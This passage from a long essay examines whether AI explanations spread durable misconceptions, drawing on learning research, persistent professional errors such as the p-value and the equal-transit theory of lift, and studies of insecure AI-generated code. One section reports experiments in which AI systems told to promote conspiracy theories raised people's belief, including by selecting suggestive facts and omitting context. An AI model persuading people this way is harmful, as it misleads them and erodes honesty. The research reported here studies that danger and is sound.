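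This illusion probably makes errors in AI explanations last longer, since those explanations are often about mechanisms. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. But the same research gives a reason to worry less. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as remarkably coarse and full of gaps. Many people who read a flawed account of a mechanism may not remember enough of it to hold a misconception. They might keep only the conclusion and the feeling of having understood.

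### Why connected beliefs are harder to replace

Psychologists call learning that requires people to revise the concepts they think with *conceptual change*. They contrast it with *knowledge enrichment*, in which people add facts to concepts they already have. Shtulman (2014) illustrates the difference with two discoveries in astronomy. When Neptune was discovered, anyone who knew what a planet was could add it to the list. But to accept that the Earth orbits the sun, people had to stop thinking of the Earth as the fixed ground beneath everything and start thinking of it as a planet.

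Many students, for example, think of heat as a substance that flows in and out of objects and can be trapped inside them. From this they may conclude that coats produce heat, that a draught lets cold in and that a metal spoon contains less heat than a wooden one in the same drawer. If a teacher corrects only a student's belief about coats, her other beliefs still imply that heat is a substance, so the old answer will continue to make sense to her. To replace it for good, she has to think of heat as a process instead, the transfer of energy between objects at different temperatures, and revise each of her conclusions to match.

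An isolated belief has no other beliefs supporting it. A student who thinks a metal cylinder near Paris still defines the kilogram can learn about the Planck constant definition and change almost nothing else they believe.

Psychologists disagree about whether intuitive beliefs form coherent theories or a collection of separate fragments. Shtulman and Harrington favour theories, partly because people hesitated over most or all of the concepts in each subject. This is weak evidence, since people could also hesitate over many separate fragments. If intuitive beliefs are fragments, something other than mutual support must keep them in place. Shtulman and Harrington suggest everyday experience and language. For example, coats feel as if they give off heat, and people talk about "warm coats" and "sunsets" all their lives.

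### Whether AI errors would be as stubborn

This research may lead readers to overestimate the danger from AI explanations. Seeing the sun appear to move every day reinforces the belief that it circles the Earth, but a student may read a particular AI error only once. Nothing she sees afterwards will remind her of the error, and few of her other beliefs will depend on it, so she may forget it or give it up at the first correction.

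That is probably true of many AI errors, but some match what people already find natural. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) tested one such error on 149 trainee primary teachers, most of whom knew little physics. They watched a video about force that lasted just over two minutes. One group saw a correct version, and the other saw a version that taught the common misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average misconception score rose from 0.34 to 0.65 in the group that saw the wrong version and hardly changed in the other (0.33 to 0.35). The two groups were equally convinced that they had understood.

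One short explanation can therefore strengthen an intuitive error considerably, at least for a few minutes. Participants took the test right after the video, and the test questions closely followed what the video had taught. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer did not test a counterintuitive error, so their experiment cannot show whether the video had this effect because the error was intuitive.

The table applies the two ideas, fit with intuition and connection to other beliefs, to errors that AI systems have made or could make. The last column is a prediction.

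| Error | Does it fit intuition? | Do other beliefs depend on it? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the result is due to chance | Yes, it answers the question people have | Yes, including what "significant" means | Probably |
| The effects of two climate policies always add up | Yes, many everyday quantities add up | Some, about which policies to combine | Probably |
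| "The drug eases joint pain", with no mention of who was studied | Yes, it is a simple rule | Few | Possibly, since it rarely looks wrong |
| A metal cylinder defines the kilogram | Neither way | Almost none | Until the person reads the new definition |
| Georgian houses have Art Deco features | No | Few | Probably not |

An error can last without support from everyday experience. Nobody sees or feels a p-value, yet the 3% reading has persisted despite decades of warnings. An error can also last when it is easy to replace, as with the kilogram, because many people will never have a reason to read the new definition. A regular chatbot user may receive the same error many times, and this repetition could reinforce the error somewhat, as daily experience reinforces intuitive theories.

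The objection is stronger for new misconceptions than for old ones. Many people already hold the errors that fit intuition best, so AI can add fewer new believers. Errors that nobody held before are more likely to fade. AI models choose students' most common wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so their most lasting effect on individuals may be to reinforce misconceptions that would otherwise have faded. Researchers could test this by teaching one group an intuitive error and another an unintuitive one, then testing both groups several months later.

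### What removes misconceptions

A *refutation text* states a misconception, says it is wrong and gives the correct explanation. In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller (2025) compared such texts with ones that gave the same explanation without the refutation. Each of 95 students read three texts of each kind. The table shows how often the students endorsed the misconceptions.

| Text | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
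|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, 32 of the 40 points of improvement from the refutation texts remained. The ordinary texts also seem to have helped, although the study had no comparison set of misconceptions that students read nothing about. Correct AI explanations may therefore remove some misconceptions without mentioning them, but would probably remove more if they mentioned them. Results from earlier studies differ on how long the benefit lasts. In some, people eventually endorsed the misconceptions as often as they had at the start.

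Students who found a text more surprising were more likely to change their minds, both immediately and after two weeks. Subtle errors may therefore be harder to correct, because a student who thinks she already knows what a p-value is may skim the correct definition without noticing that it differs from hers.

A short lesson can improve people's answers without removing the old theory. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial that covered either living things or matter and refuted common misconceptions. In the subject they had studied, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. But the tutorial did not reduce the extra time students needed for counterintuitive statements.

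Conversations with AI can strengthen or weaken beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief in the first three experiments.

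| AI system | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points.

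The third experiment comes closest to an ordinary flawed explanation. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o could raise belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Explanations that omit a condition may mislead readers in a similar way, though they aren't meant to change anyone's mind.

After the AI had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation, in which an AI told them about the deception and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. So a false belief from AI is not always hard to remove. But this correction addressed every false claim and came within minutes, before participants had used the belief for anything. Costello and colleagues also measured belief by asking about it directly. In the warehouse experiment, people who knew that the closet was empty still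 used the paint to explain the fire, and a belief rating would not have shown that.

AI corrections can last much longer than a single session. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the reduction persisted two months later. Corbett and Tangen's corrections of misconceptions about psychology also lasted two months. These results are some of the best evidence that AI can raise the correction rate.

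It is less clear whether such a correction protects people against similar false beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested people soon after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points more than conversations about an unrelated topic did. One to two months later, the researchers asked about new events. People who had received the correction after the first attempt on Trump were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the correction had no measurable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a church.

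In the conspiracy experiments, participants first told the researchers what they believed, and the AI had instructions to dispute it. A student with the 3% reading has little reason to mention it to a chatbot, because she thinks she understands p-values. The chatbot may get a chance to correct her only if she asks it to check a paragraph where she has used the wrong definition.

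## How professions have taught errors for decades

Premise 4 concerns institutions as well as individuals. Lecturers and textbook authors could also correct a student's 3% reading of the p-value, but only if they know the correct reading themselves. In three cases from before AI, trained people passed on a false or unsupported claim for years, and in two of these cases critics had already explained the mistake in print.

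### Psychologists and the p-value

In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) tested whether psychology students and their teachers at German universities understood p-values. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) describes the test in detail. Participants read about an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 and marked six statements about it as true or false. All six were false, and the instructions mentioned that this was possible. The students had all passed at least one course that covered significance tests.

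The table shows how many people believed the four most popular statements. The last column comes from a 1986 study by Michael Oakes, who had put the same statements to 70 British academic psychologists. (The "null hypothesis" here is that the treatment makes no difference.)

| False statement | German students (44) | German psychologists not teaching statistics (39) | German statistics teachers (30) | British psychologists, 1986 (70) |
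|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32% | 26% | 17% | 36% |
| You can deduce the probability that the treatment works | 59% | 33% | 33% | 66% |
| You know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | 68% | 67% | 73% | 86% |
| If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 41% | 49% | 37% | 60% |
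| At least one of the six | 100% | 90% | 80% | 97% |

Some teachers may have read the third statement as describing how often researchers make a mistake when the treatment does nothing, which would be closer to the truth. But even excluding that statement, at least 37% of the statistics teachers believed something false about the p-value.

The error entered psychology through its first statistics textbooks. *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes how American psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s wanted an objective way to tell real effects from chance. Statisticians offered two rival theories, one by Ronald Fisher and the other by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Most textbook writers merged them into a single method without telling readers that the theories were rivals. J. P. Guilford's 1942 textbook, probably the most widely read, sometimes explained the significance level correctly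 and sometimes as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By the mid-1950s, more than 80% of articles in four leading psychology journals used significance tests.

Critics soon pointed out the mistake, but some people who knew about it still taught it. In 1960 the psychologist Jum Nunnally complained that his colleagues misused and misunderstood these tests. Yet in his own 1975 textbook, he told readers that a result significant at the 5% level would hold up in future studies with odds of 95 out of 100. Haller and Krauss found eight different interpretations of a significant result in three pages of that book, according to *Hypothesis Testing and Confidence Interval Misinterpretations in Textbooks*.

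More recent textbooks were no better. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-selling ones in the United States and Canada. Of the 28 that defined or explained statistical significance, 25 got it wrong, and 24 of those gave some version of the claim that a significant result has less than a 5% chance of being due to chance. The textbook writers may have copied from similar sources, or the mistake may be tempting to anyone who writes for beginners.

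*Failing grade, or a C+?*, a 2019 blog post, tentatively defends this wording. But even if the wording is acceptable, at least ten of the 28 books are still wrong, because they also say that a significant result confirms the researchers' hypothesis.

Psychologists could hold these beliefs for a whole career with few consequences for themselves. A researcher who misreads p = 0.03 gets the same number from the software as one who understands it, and journals are as likely to publish the paper. Repeating an experiment may expose a false finding, but Gigerenzer argues that the error itself discouraged replication, because people who believe that a significant result will almost certainly recur have little reason to check. A 1959 analysis of 362 psychology articles found no replications.

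Career incentives could also explain why researchers kept using the tests without understanding them. Gigerenzer counters with the experience of Geoffrey Loftus, who became editor of the journal *Memory & Cognition* in the 1990s and asked authors for graphs and descriptive statistics instead of routine p-values. Many insisted on p-values anyway. This suggests that they believed in them, but they also had a practical reason to keep reporting them, because other journals still expected p-values.

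The errors had still not been fully corrected by the time of the textbook survey, 77 years after Guilford's book. Gigerenzer and colleagues saw no improvement between the British study and the German one, but their figures are slightly more encouraging. German academics were less likely than British academics to believe each of the four statements in the table, and only half as likely to think they could deduce the probability that the treatment works. However, they were more likely to believe the two statements that the table omits, which treat a significant result as absolute proof. The samples are small and come from different countries, so they are weak evidence of change over time.

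Later surveys have the same problem. In Spain, 16% of psychologists who specialised in methodology believed that a significant result would almost certainly recur, compared with 37% of the German statistics teachers. But only about one in ten psychologists who received the Spanish survey replied, and those who knew more statistics may have been more willing to answer.

### Air over a wing

Many textbooks explain lift, the upward force on a wing, with the *equal transit time* theory. In this theory, air that separates at the front of the wing must meet again at the back. The top of the wing is more curved than the bottom, so the air passing over it has farther to go and must travel faster. Faster air has lower pressure, according to Bernoulli's equation, so the higher pressure below pushes the wing up.

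The air above a wing does move faster, and its pressure is lower, but nothing makes the two streams meet again. In *How do wings work?*, Babinsky (2003) describes filming lines of smoke as they flowed past a wing in a wind tunnel. The smoke above the wing reached the back well before the smoke below it. A wing doesn't need a longer upper surface either. A boat's sail works as a vertical wing, although it is a thin sheet with the same length on both sides.

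The theory also predicts too little lift, as NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* points out. Suppose that the upper surface of a light aircraft's wing is 2% longer than the lower one and that the aircraft flies at 60 metres per second. If the air above travels 2% faster than the air below, Bernoulli's equation gives a pressure difference of

½ρv²(1.02² − 1) = ½ × 1.2 × 60² × 0.0404 ≈ 87 pascals,

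where ρ is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre and v is the speed. An aircraft that weighs 1,100 kilograms and has 16 square metres of wing needs about 670 pascals to stay up. The theory accounts for about an eighth of that.

Babinsky's own explanation starts with how a wing bends the flow of air. Air that follows a curve needs an inward force, so the pressure must be higher on the outside of the curve. The pressure rises with distance from the centre of the curve at the rate ρv²/R, where ρ is the air's density, v is its speed and R is the curve's radius. Above the wing, the air curves downwards around the surface, so the pressure falls from normal far above the wing to below normal at its surface. Below the wing, the curve raises the pressure at the surface above normal.

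Accounts differ on how the error entered teaching. Wild (2021), in *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy*, traces it to eighteenth-century mathematicians, whose simplified theory of fluids implied equal transit times but also wrongly implied no lift. Others blame a diagram that the aerodynamics pioneer Ludwig Prandtl published in 1922. Textbook authors could also have reinvented the error many times, because an explanation based on Bernoulli's equation needs a reason why the air on top moves faster, and the longer path is an easy one to give.

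Schoolteachers, textbook authors and flight instructors spread the theory. Babinsky believed that the Royal Air Force's instruction manuals contained it, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for helicopter instructors still contained it in 2012. When Babinsky lectures to school pupils, he begins with the wrong explanation and asks who has heard it. He says in the University of Cambridge's *How wings really work* that about 95% raise their hands and only a handful know that it is wrong.

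The theory has lasted partly because believing it does most people no harm. Passengers don't use it, and pilots fly by speed and the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, whatever they think makes the air on top go faster. The Raskin Center, discussing the computer designer Jef Raskin's writing on wings, argues that believers never meet a situation they would recognise as proof that they are wrong.

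Aeronautical engineers would quickly discover the error in practice, since a design based on the mistaken theory would not produce the expected lift. They also didn't learn the theory as students. Wild reports that teaching about lift has recently changed in schools, pilot training and even undergraduate physics, while the basic theory taught to engineers has stayed the same. According to *Misunderstanding Flight Part 1* (2023), engineering students typically begin by measuring the pressures around a wing in a wind tunnel. Engineers also have better mathematical training than most pilots and teachers, so practical testing may not be the only thing that protected them.

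By the early twentieth century, specialists understood lift well enough to recognise this error, but it was difficult to get their knowledge into other people's textbooks. Norman Smith criticised the usual account in print in 1972, about half a century before Wild described the changes in teaching as recent.

Critics of the textbook explanation of lift may have slowed its correction by disagreeing with each other. *Misunderstanding Flight Part 1* reviews 140 educational articles on lift published since 1920, many of which offer a "correct" explanation that conflicts with the others. Some authors explain lift by pressure and others by the wing pushing air downwards, and they often treat these as competing explanations. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) attributes some of the confusion to scientists emphasising different parts of a complicated process. A teacher who suspected that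 her textbook was wrong would have had trouble choosing a replacement explanation.

### A claim that grew by citation

Research papers can also give a claim more authority than its evidence deserves. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published a study in the *BMJ* of one such claim, about the muscle-wasting disease inclusion body myositis. Researchers had proposed that patients' muscle produces beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscle.

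Greenberg traced 242 papers that addressed the claim and the 675 citations between them. The original support came from a few papers by one laboratory. Other laboratories published results that weakened or contradicted the claim, but later authors rarely cited them. About 94% of citations to the original data went to the supportive papers.

Most of the growth came from papers that contained no new data on the question. Authors cited reviews, which cited earlier reviews, and Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations that supported the claim. Such chains multiply fast. If ten reviews cite one experiment, and ten later papers each cite all ten reviews, 100 chains lead from the later papers to the experiment. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications for research funding.

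Doctors and peer reviewers had little chance to notice that the claim was weak. Doctors had no effective treatment for the disease, so treatment results could not suggest which theory was right. Peer reviewers could see that a sentence had a citation, but they would have had to follow the chain of citations back to its source to learn how little evidence supported the claim. Greenberg did this for every paper he could find.

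His study shows that the claim's authority was unfounded, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Greenberg also worked on the disease, so he was not a neutral outsider. Researchers kept debating the role of amyloid after 2009, so this case has no clear date of correction. It supports a weaker form of premise 4, since it shows how a research field can overlook published contrary evidence.

### When practice exposes an error

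In all three cases, people could hold the belief and still do their jobs. Psychologists got published, pilots landed safely and neurologists treated their patients no worse than anyone else could. This suggests that a taught error lasts when it causes no trouble for the people who believe it. The comparison between engineers and pilots is the best evidence for this, because only the engineers had to calculate lift. The rest of the evidence is weaker, since these cases are well known because the errors lasted. Errors corrected within a year leave little trace in the literature.

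Medicine's mistaken explanation of peptic ulcers seems to be a counterexample, because it did serious harm and lasted for decades even though doctors see their patients' outcomes. For much of the twentieth century, doctors learned that excess stomach acid, often brought on by stress, caused these sores in the stomach and upper gut. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked them to a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can kill. (Common painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the other ulcers.) By then, many patients had suffered for years or lost part of their stomach to surgery.

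Doctors mistook the harm for part of the disease, so it didn't lead them to the error. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, which seemed to confirm the theory. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, so doctors concluded that ulcers were chronic and prescribed the drugs again. Nothing in an ordinary clinic showed them what would have happened with antibiotics.

The condition therefore needs to be narrower. Harm helps to correct an error only if people can tell that the error caused it, which usually requires a comparison. In trials, ulcers returned far less often in patients whose infection was gone than in patients who had only taken acid-reducing drugs. A panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, about a decade after Warren and Marshall's discovery. That was slow for the patients but much faster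 than the correction of errors about p-values or equal transit times.

The ulcer case also differs from the other two because no specialist knew the right answer for most of that time. Doctors were teaching the best available theory, whereas statisticians and aerodynamicists could have corrected the textbooks at any point.

A patient's outcome is therefore a less reliable external check than it might appear. A nurse who learns from a chatbot to give ten times the right dose will probably discover the mistake soon. If she learns a dose that is slightly too low, some of her patients will recover more slowly, but she may never connect this with the dose because some patients always recover slowly.

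### AI and textbooks as carriers of error

Long before chatbots, many readers learned the same error from textbooks. A student who picked two of the 28 psychology textbooks at random would have found the 3% reading in both about 73% of the time (24/28 × 23/27), so consulting a second source was little help.

But textbooks serve separate audiences. Engineers learned about lift from their own books and courses, so the equal transit time theory could circulate for decades among schoolteachers and pilots without spreading to the people who design aircraft. A chatbot serves all of these groups, so any mistake it makes can reach a pupil, a pilot and an engineering student in the same week. BBVA OpenMind, a science website, has listed ChatGPT among the places where people can find the theory, though current models may well explain lift correctly.

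When experts already know about an error, AI can correct it much faster than textbooks can. Old textbooks stay in use for years, whereas developers release new AI models every few months, and those models learn from the critics' articles as well as from the faulty textbooks. A model that explains p-values correctly could help psychology students more than decades of complaints in journals have, although a better source doesn't by itself correct people who have already been misled. This advantage largely disappears when the experts are wrong too. A chatbot in 1975 would have told patients that acid and stress caused their ulcers, and nearly all the medical literature would have supported that answer.

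Changes to a textbook are easier to see than changes to a chatbot. Gigerenzer and colleagues could report that a widely used statistics textbook by William Hays gained a chapter on Bayesian methods in 1963 and lost it in later editions, because both versions are still in libraries. Hays told Gigerenzer that his publisher had wanted a simpler book. When a developer updates a chatbot, its explanation of p-values may get better or worse, but the developer normally doesn't tell users which explanations changed, so a student who learned the old one has no reason to ask again.

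Readers of a textbook can also check that they have the same text. A lecturer who finds a mistake on page 214 can tell the whole class to cross it out. She can't do that with a chatbot, because each student has received a different answer in a private conversation, and some of the answers may be right. Students can save and compare their answers, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

The same difference affects researchers. Cassidy and colleagues scanned the relevant passages from their textbooks and put them online, so anyone can dispute their verdicts. Auditors of a chatbot have to ask it the same question many times and save the replies, which are still only a sample of what users saw. Researchers will still be able to read Guilford's textbook in 2060, but they will not be able to test a chatbot that its developer has withdrawn unless the developer released the model for others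 to run.

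## Programmers and insecure code as a test case

Programming is a good test of the argument because programmers adopted AI assistants early and researchers can count the security flaws in their code. These flaws resemble subtle flaws in explanations, since an insecure program usually runs normally and its author may notice nothing until someone attacks it. But code is not an explanation, and an insecure program does not show that its author believes anything false. Most of the counts therefore bear on premises 1 and 2, which concern flaws and whether people notice them. Far fewer studies cover what programmers believe afterwards.

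### One passage of code in 180,000 apps

Programmers were copying insecure code long before AI wrote any. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. They extracted the site's security-related passages, labelled 1,360 of them by hand as secure or insecure, and trained a classifier to label the rest. They found such passages in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure passage.

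Only about 30% of the passages on the site were insecure, so programmers had not copied at random. One passage appeared in 180,388 apps, or 92% of those with insecure code. It switched off the check on certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. A banking app with this code connects to the bank as usual, but it would also connect to a criminal's computer posing as the bank. Programmers often disable the check to get rid of an error message, so the code seems to them to solve a problem.

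Other users had posted warnings under this passage. In general, programmers copied insecure passages with warnings more often than those without, perhaps because popular passages attract both copying and comments. Fischer and colleagues could not prove that every copy came from Stack Overflow, since some programmers may have found the same code elsewhere. Either way, one error spread to a large part of programmers' work without AI, and a published correction did not stop it.

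Whether AI makes this worse depends on what it replaces. Fischer and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Acar and colleagues in which programmers who used Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked best but was least secure. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code, but less of it worked.

### The first tests of Copilot

In June 2021, GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs and collected up to 25 suggestions for each. They checked the resulting 1,689 programs by hand or with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

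The researchers chose situations in which an obvious solution could be insecure, so that figure does not measure the share of insecure code in everyday use. Another group found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to a set of ordinary programming problems.

Some of the insecure code Copilot suggested followed outdated advice. Careful websites store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that a thief who steals the database cannot simply read. Programmers once considered a hashing method called MD5 safe for this, and later a single round of a stronger method, SHA-256, with random data added. Both are fast, which lets a thief test huge numbers of guesses, so experts now recommend deliberately slow methods such as bcrypt. Copilot kept suggesting the old methods because much of the code it had learned from still used them. A chatbot makes the same kind of mistake when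 it gives the old definition of the kilogram.

### Whether programmers catch the flaws

Programmers can reject or repair what an assistant suggests, so testing premise 2 requires studies of people. The best-known study is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022). Its 47 participants were mostly students, with a few professionals. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours.

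Two researchers classed each solution as secure, partly secure, insecure or impossible to judge. In one task, for example, participants had to write a function that opens files in one folder and no other. A solution counted as secure only if it blocked both of two well-known tricks for reaching files elsewhere. The table shows the share of fully secure solutions. (The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.)

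| Task | Language | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The statistical evidence is weaker than Perry and colleagues suggest when they conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. The group without AI had 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for experience and for the number of comparisons, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. For all five tasks together, p was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

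One of the paper's most striking results may also be based on an error. In the database task, 36% of the people with AI wrote code that let an attacker insert commands. The text gives 7% for the others, but a table implies 21%, and only 21% makes that group's results add up to 100%. With that figure, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

On every task, participants with AI also rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for those with AI and 2.0 for those without. Within the AI group, people who wrote insecure solutions trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure ones. This fits automation bias, although people who knew more about security may simply have had better reasons to distrust the assistant.

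*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which it is easy to mishandle memory. Half the students had an assistant based on another Codex model. Three of the researchers read all the code without knowing who had written it. Functions that passed the basic tests had an average of 2.24 severe weaknesses with AI and 2.14 without. Among functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a program, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe weaknesses per line of code.

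The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing a specific fact, such as which encryption method is safe, so a person who accepted the first working answer could easily get them wrong. The shopping list task mainly required careful memory management, and students made many mistakes with or without AI. The choice of C matters too, since Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task, where the assistant often replied in the wrong language and nobody copied its answers directly.

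Both studies relied mainly on students, but Sandoval and colleagues recruited from courses on operating systems and application security, and most of their participants had used C before. Some of Perry and colleagues' participants barely knew JavaScript, and one said the machine knew more than they did. The students in the C study also had two weeks instead of two hours, and they had tests to run on their code. Their assistant offered short completions, whereas Perry and colleagues' participants could ask for a whole function.

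Sandoval and colleagues also found that students in the group with AI had typed 60% of the code themselves, and that this code contained 63% of the flaws. The assistant was therefore about as error-prone as the students. It helped them finish more functions, so the functions that compiled contained 451 severe weaknesses, compared with 290 in the group without AI.

Results for professionals fall between the two. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to write two Java programs, one without Copilot and one with it, by then running on GPT-4o. One program had to connect securely to a server, so participants could make the certificate mistake that Fischer and colleagues had found in so many apps. Copilot helped more people write working code, but it did not significantly improve or worsen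 security. Everyone knew that the researchers would judge security, yet only two participants mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Many participants did not recognise that their finished code was insecure.

### Flaws in current code

These assistants are old, and current models write safer code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tested the strongest models of October 2026 on BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. The leading closed models produced working, secure code in 56% to 59% of tasks, compared with 26% to 33% for a group of weaker open models. Across 13 models, those that solved harder programming problems also had fewer security issues per thousand lines.

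The October results contradict an earlier study by Wessling, which *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites. Wessling found that 45% of AI code samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better than others. The October results are more recent and include stronger models, so they better reflect the present situation.

Even the best models write a lot of code that works but isn't secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* also used SusVibes, whose tasks come from real software projects. Every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on tests of whether the code worked than on security tests. This supports premise 1 for code, because users can easily see whether a program works but rarely test whether it is secure.

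A consistent weakness in a model reaches many users in the same form, while a random lapse affects only one program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) can help distinguish the two. It gives six leading models the same security problem at three sizes, which differ in how much of the project the model has to write, and credits a model only if it succeeds at all three. A model that fails at every size probably has a consistent weakness.

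Studies of published code give lower figures than most benchmarks. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1%. Python code did worst. Fu and colleagues checked shorter passages in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) and later work, and Mousavi and colleagues put the share with weaknesses at about 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because the researchers used different samples and checks. Neither shows that AI made software less secure, because that would require a comparison with similar code written by people.

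Flaws can also spread from old code to new without anyone believing anything false. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines AI agents that read a project's existing code before adding to it, and warns that each vulnerability can become a template for more. Sandoval and colleagues had earlier found that when a student made a certain memory mistake first, the assistant often suggested the same mistake elsewhere. This feedback loop in the code would become part of a feedback loop in belief only if programmers also concluded from the code that the method was safe.

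### A flawed program is not a false belief

Two programmers each build a login page. The first knows that a single round of SHA-256 is too weak for passwords, but she lets an agent write the page and doesn't read the code, which uses SHA-256. The second believes that one round is enough, but his software automatically uses bcrypt, so his page is secure. A scan of the two pages would flag only the first, so it would miss the programmer who adds to the share holding a misconception.

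Programmers like the first do exist. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them write code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. None mentioned security in their first request for code, not even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. A researcher who examined only the code might have concluded that these engineers did not know about the danger.

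The table shows how close each study came to measuring belief.

| Study | What it recorded about belief | Test of knowledge without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Pearce and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Perry and colleagues | How secure people thought their own code was | No |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Nothing about security | No |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Whether people thought their own code was secure | No |
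| Bappy and colleagues | What engineers said about security in interviews | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Understanding of a programming library | Yes |

A programmer's confidence in her code is a belief, but it isn't necessarily a misconception about how something works. Someone who overrates the security of her database code may wrongly think that attackers can't insert commands into it, or she may understand the danger and assume that the assistant dealt with it. The ratings that Perry and colleagues collected can't distinguish between these two cases.

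One of their participants seems to have learned something false. The assistant gave this person encryption code that created an authentication tag, which reveals whether anyone has tampered with a message, but the code did not return the tag with the message. Perry and colleagues write that the participant therefore thought the tag was unnecessary. An omission in AI output could become a misconception in this way, but this is one case, and nobody tested whether the belief lasted beyond the session.

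Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did test people without AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a statistically significant gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them more.

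The result is evidence that people learned less, but not that they carried errors over from the assistant. The assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks, so people had few errors to learn from it. The scores also don't show whether the wrong answers came from a shared misconception or from scattered guesses.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who let it write all the code averaged 39%, and those who repeatedly asked it to find or check their errors averaged 24%. People who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and people who had it write code and then asked questions to understand that code averaged 86%. These groups had between two and seven members, and more curious people may have chosen to ask more questions. Still, the people who sought explanations scored highest, as one would expect if the explanations were mostly correct. If an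 explanation is wrong, paying the same attention to it could make people more likely to retain the error.

### The missing test

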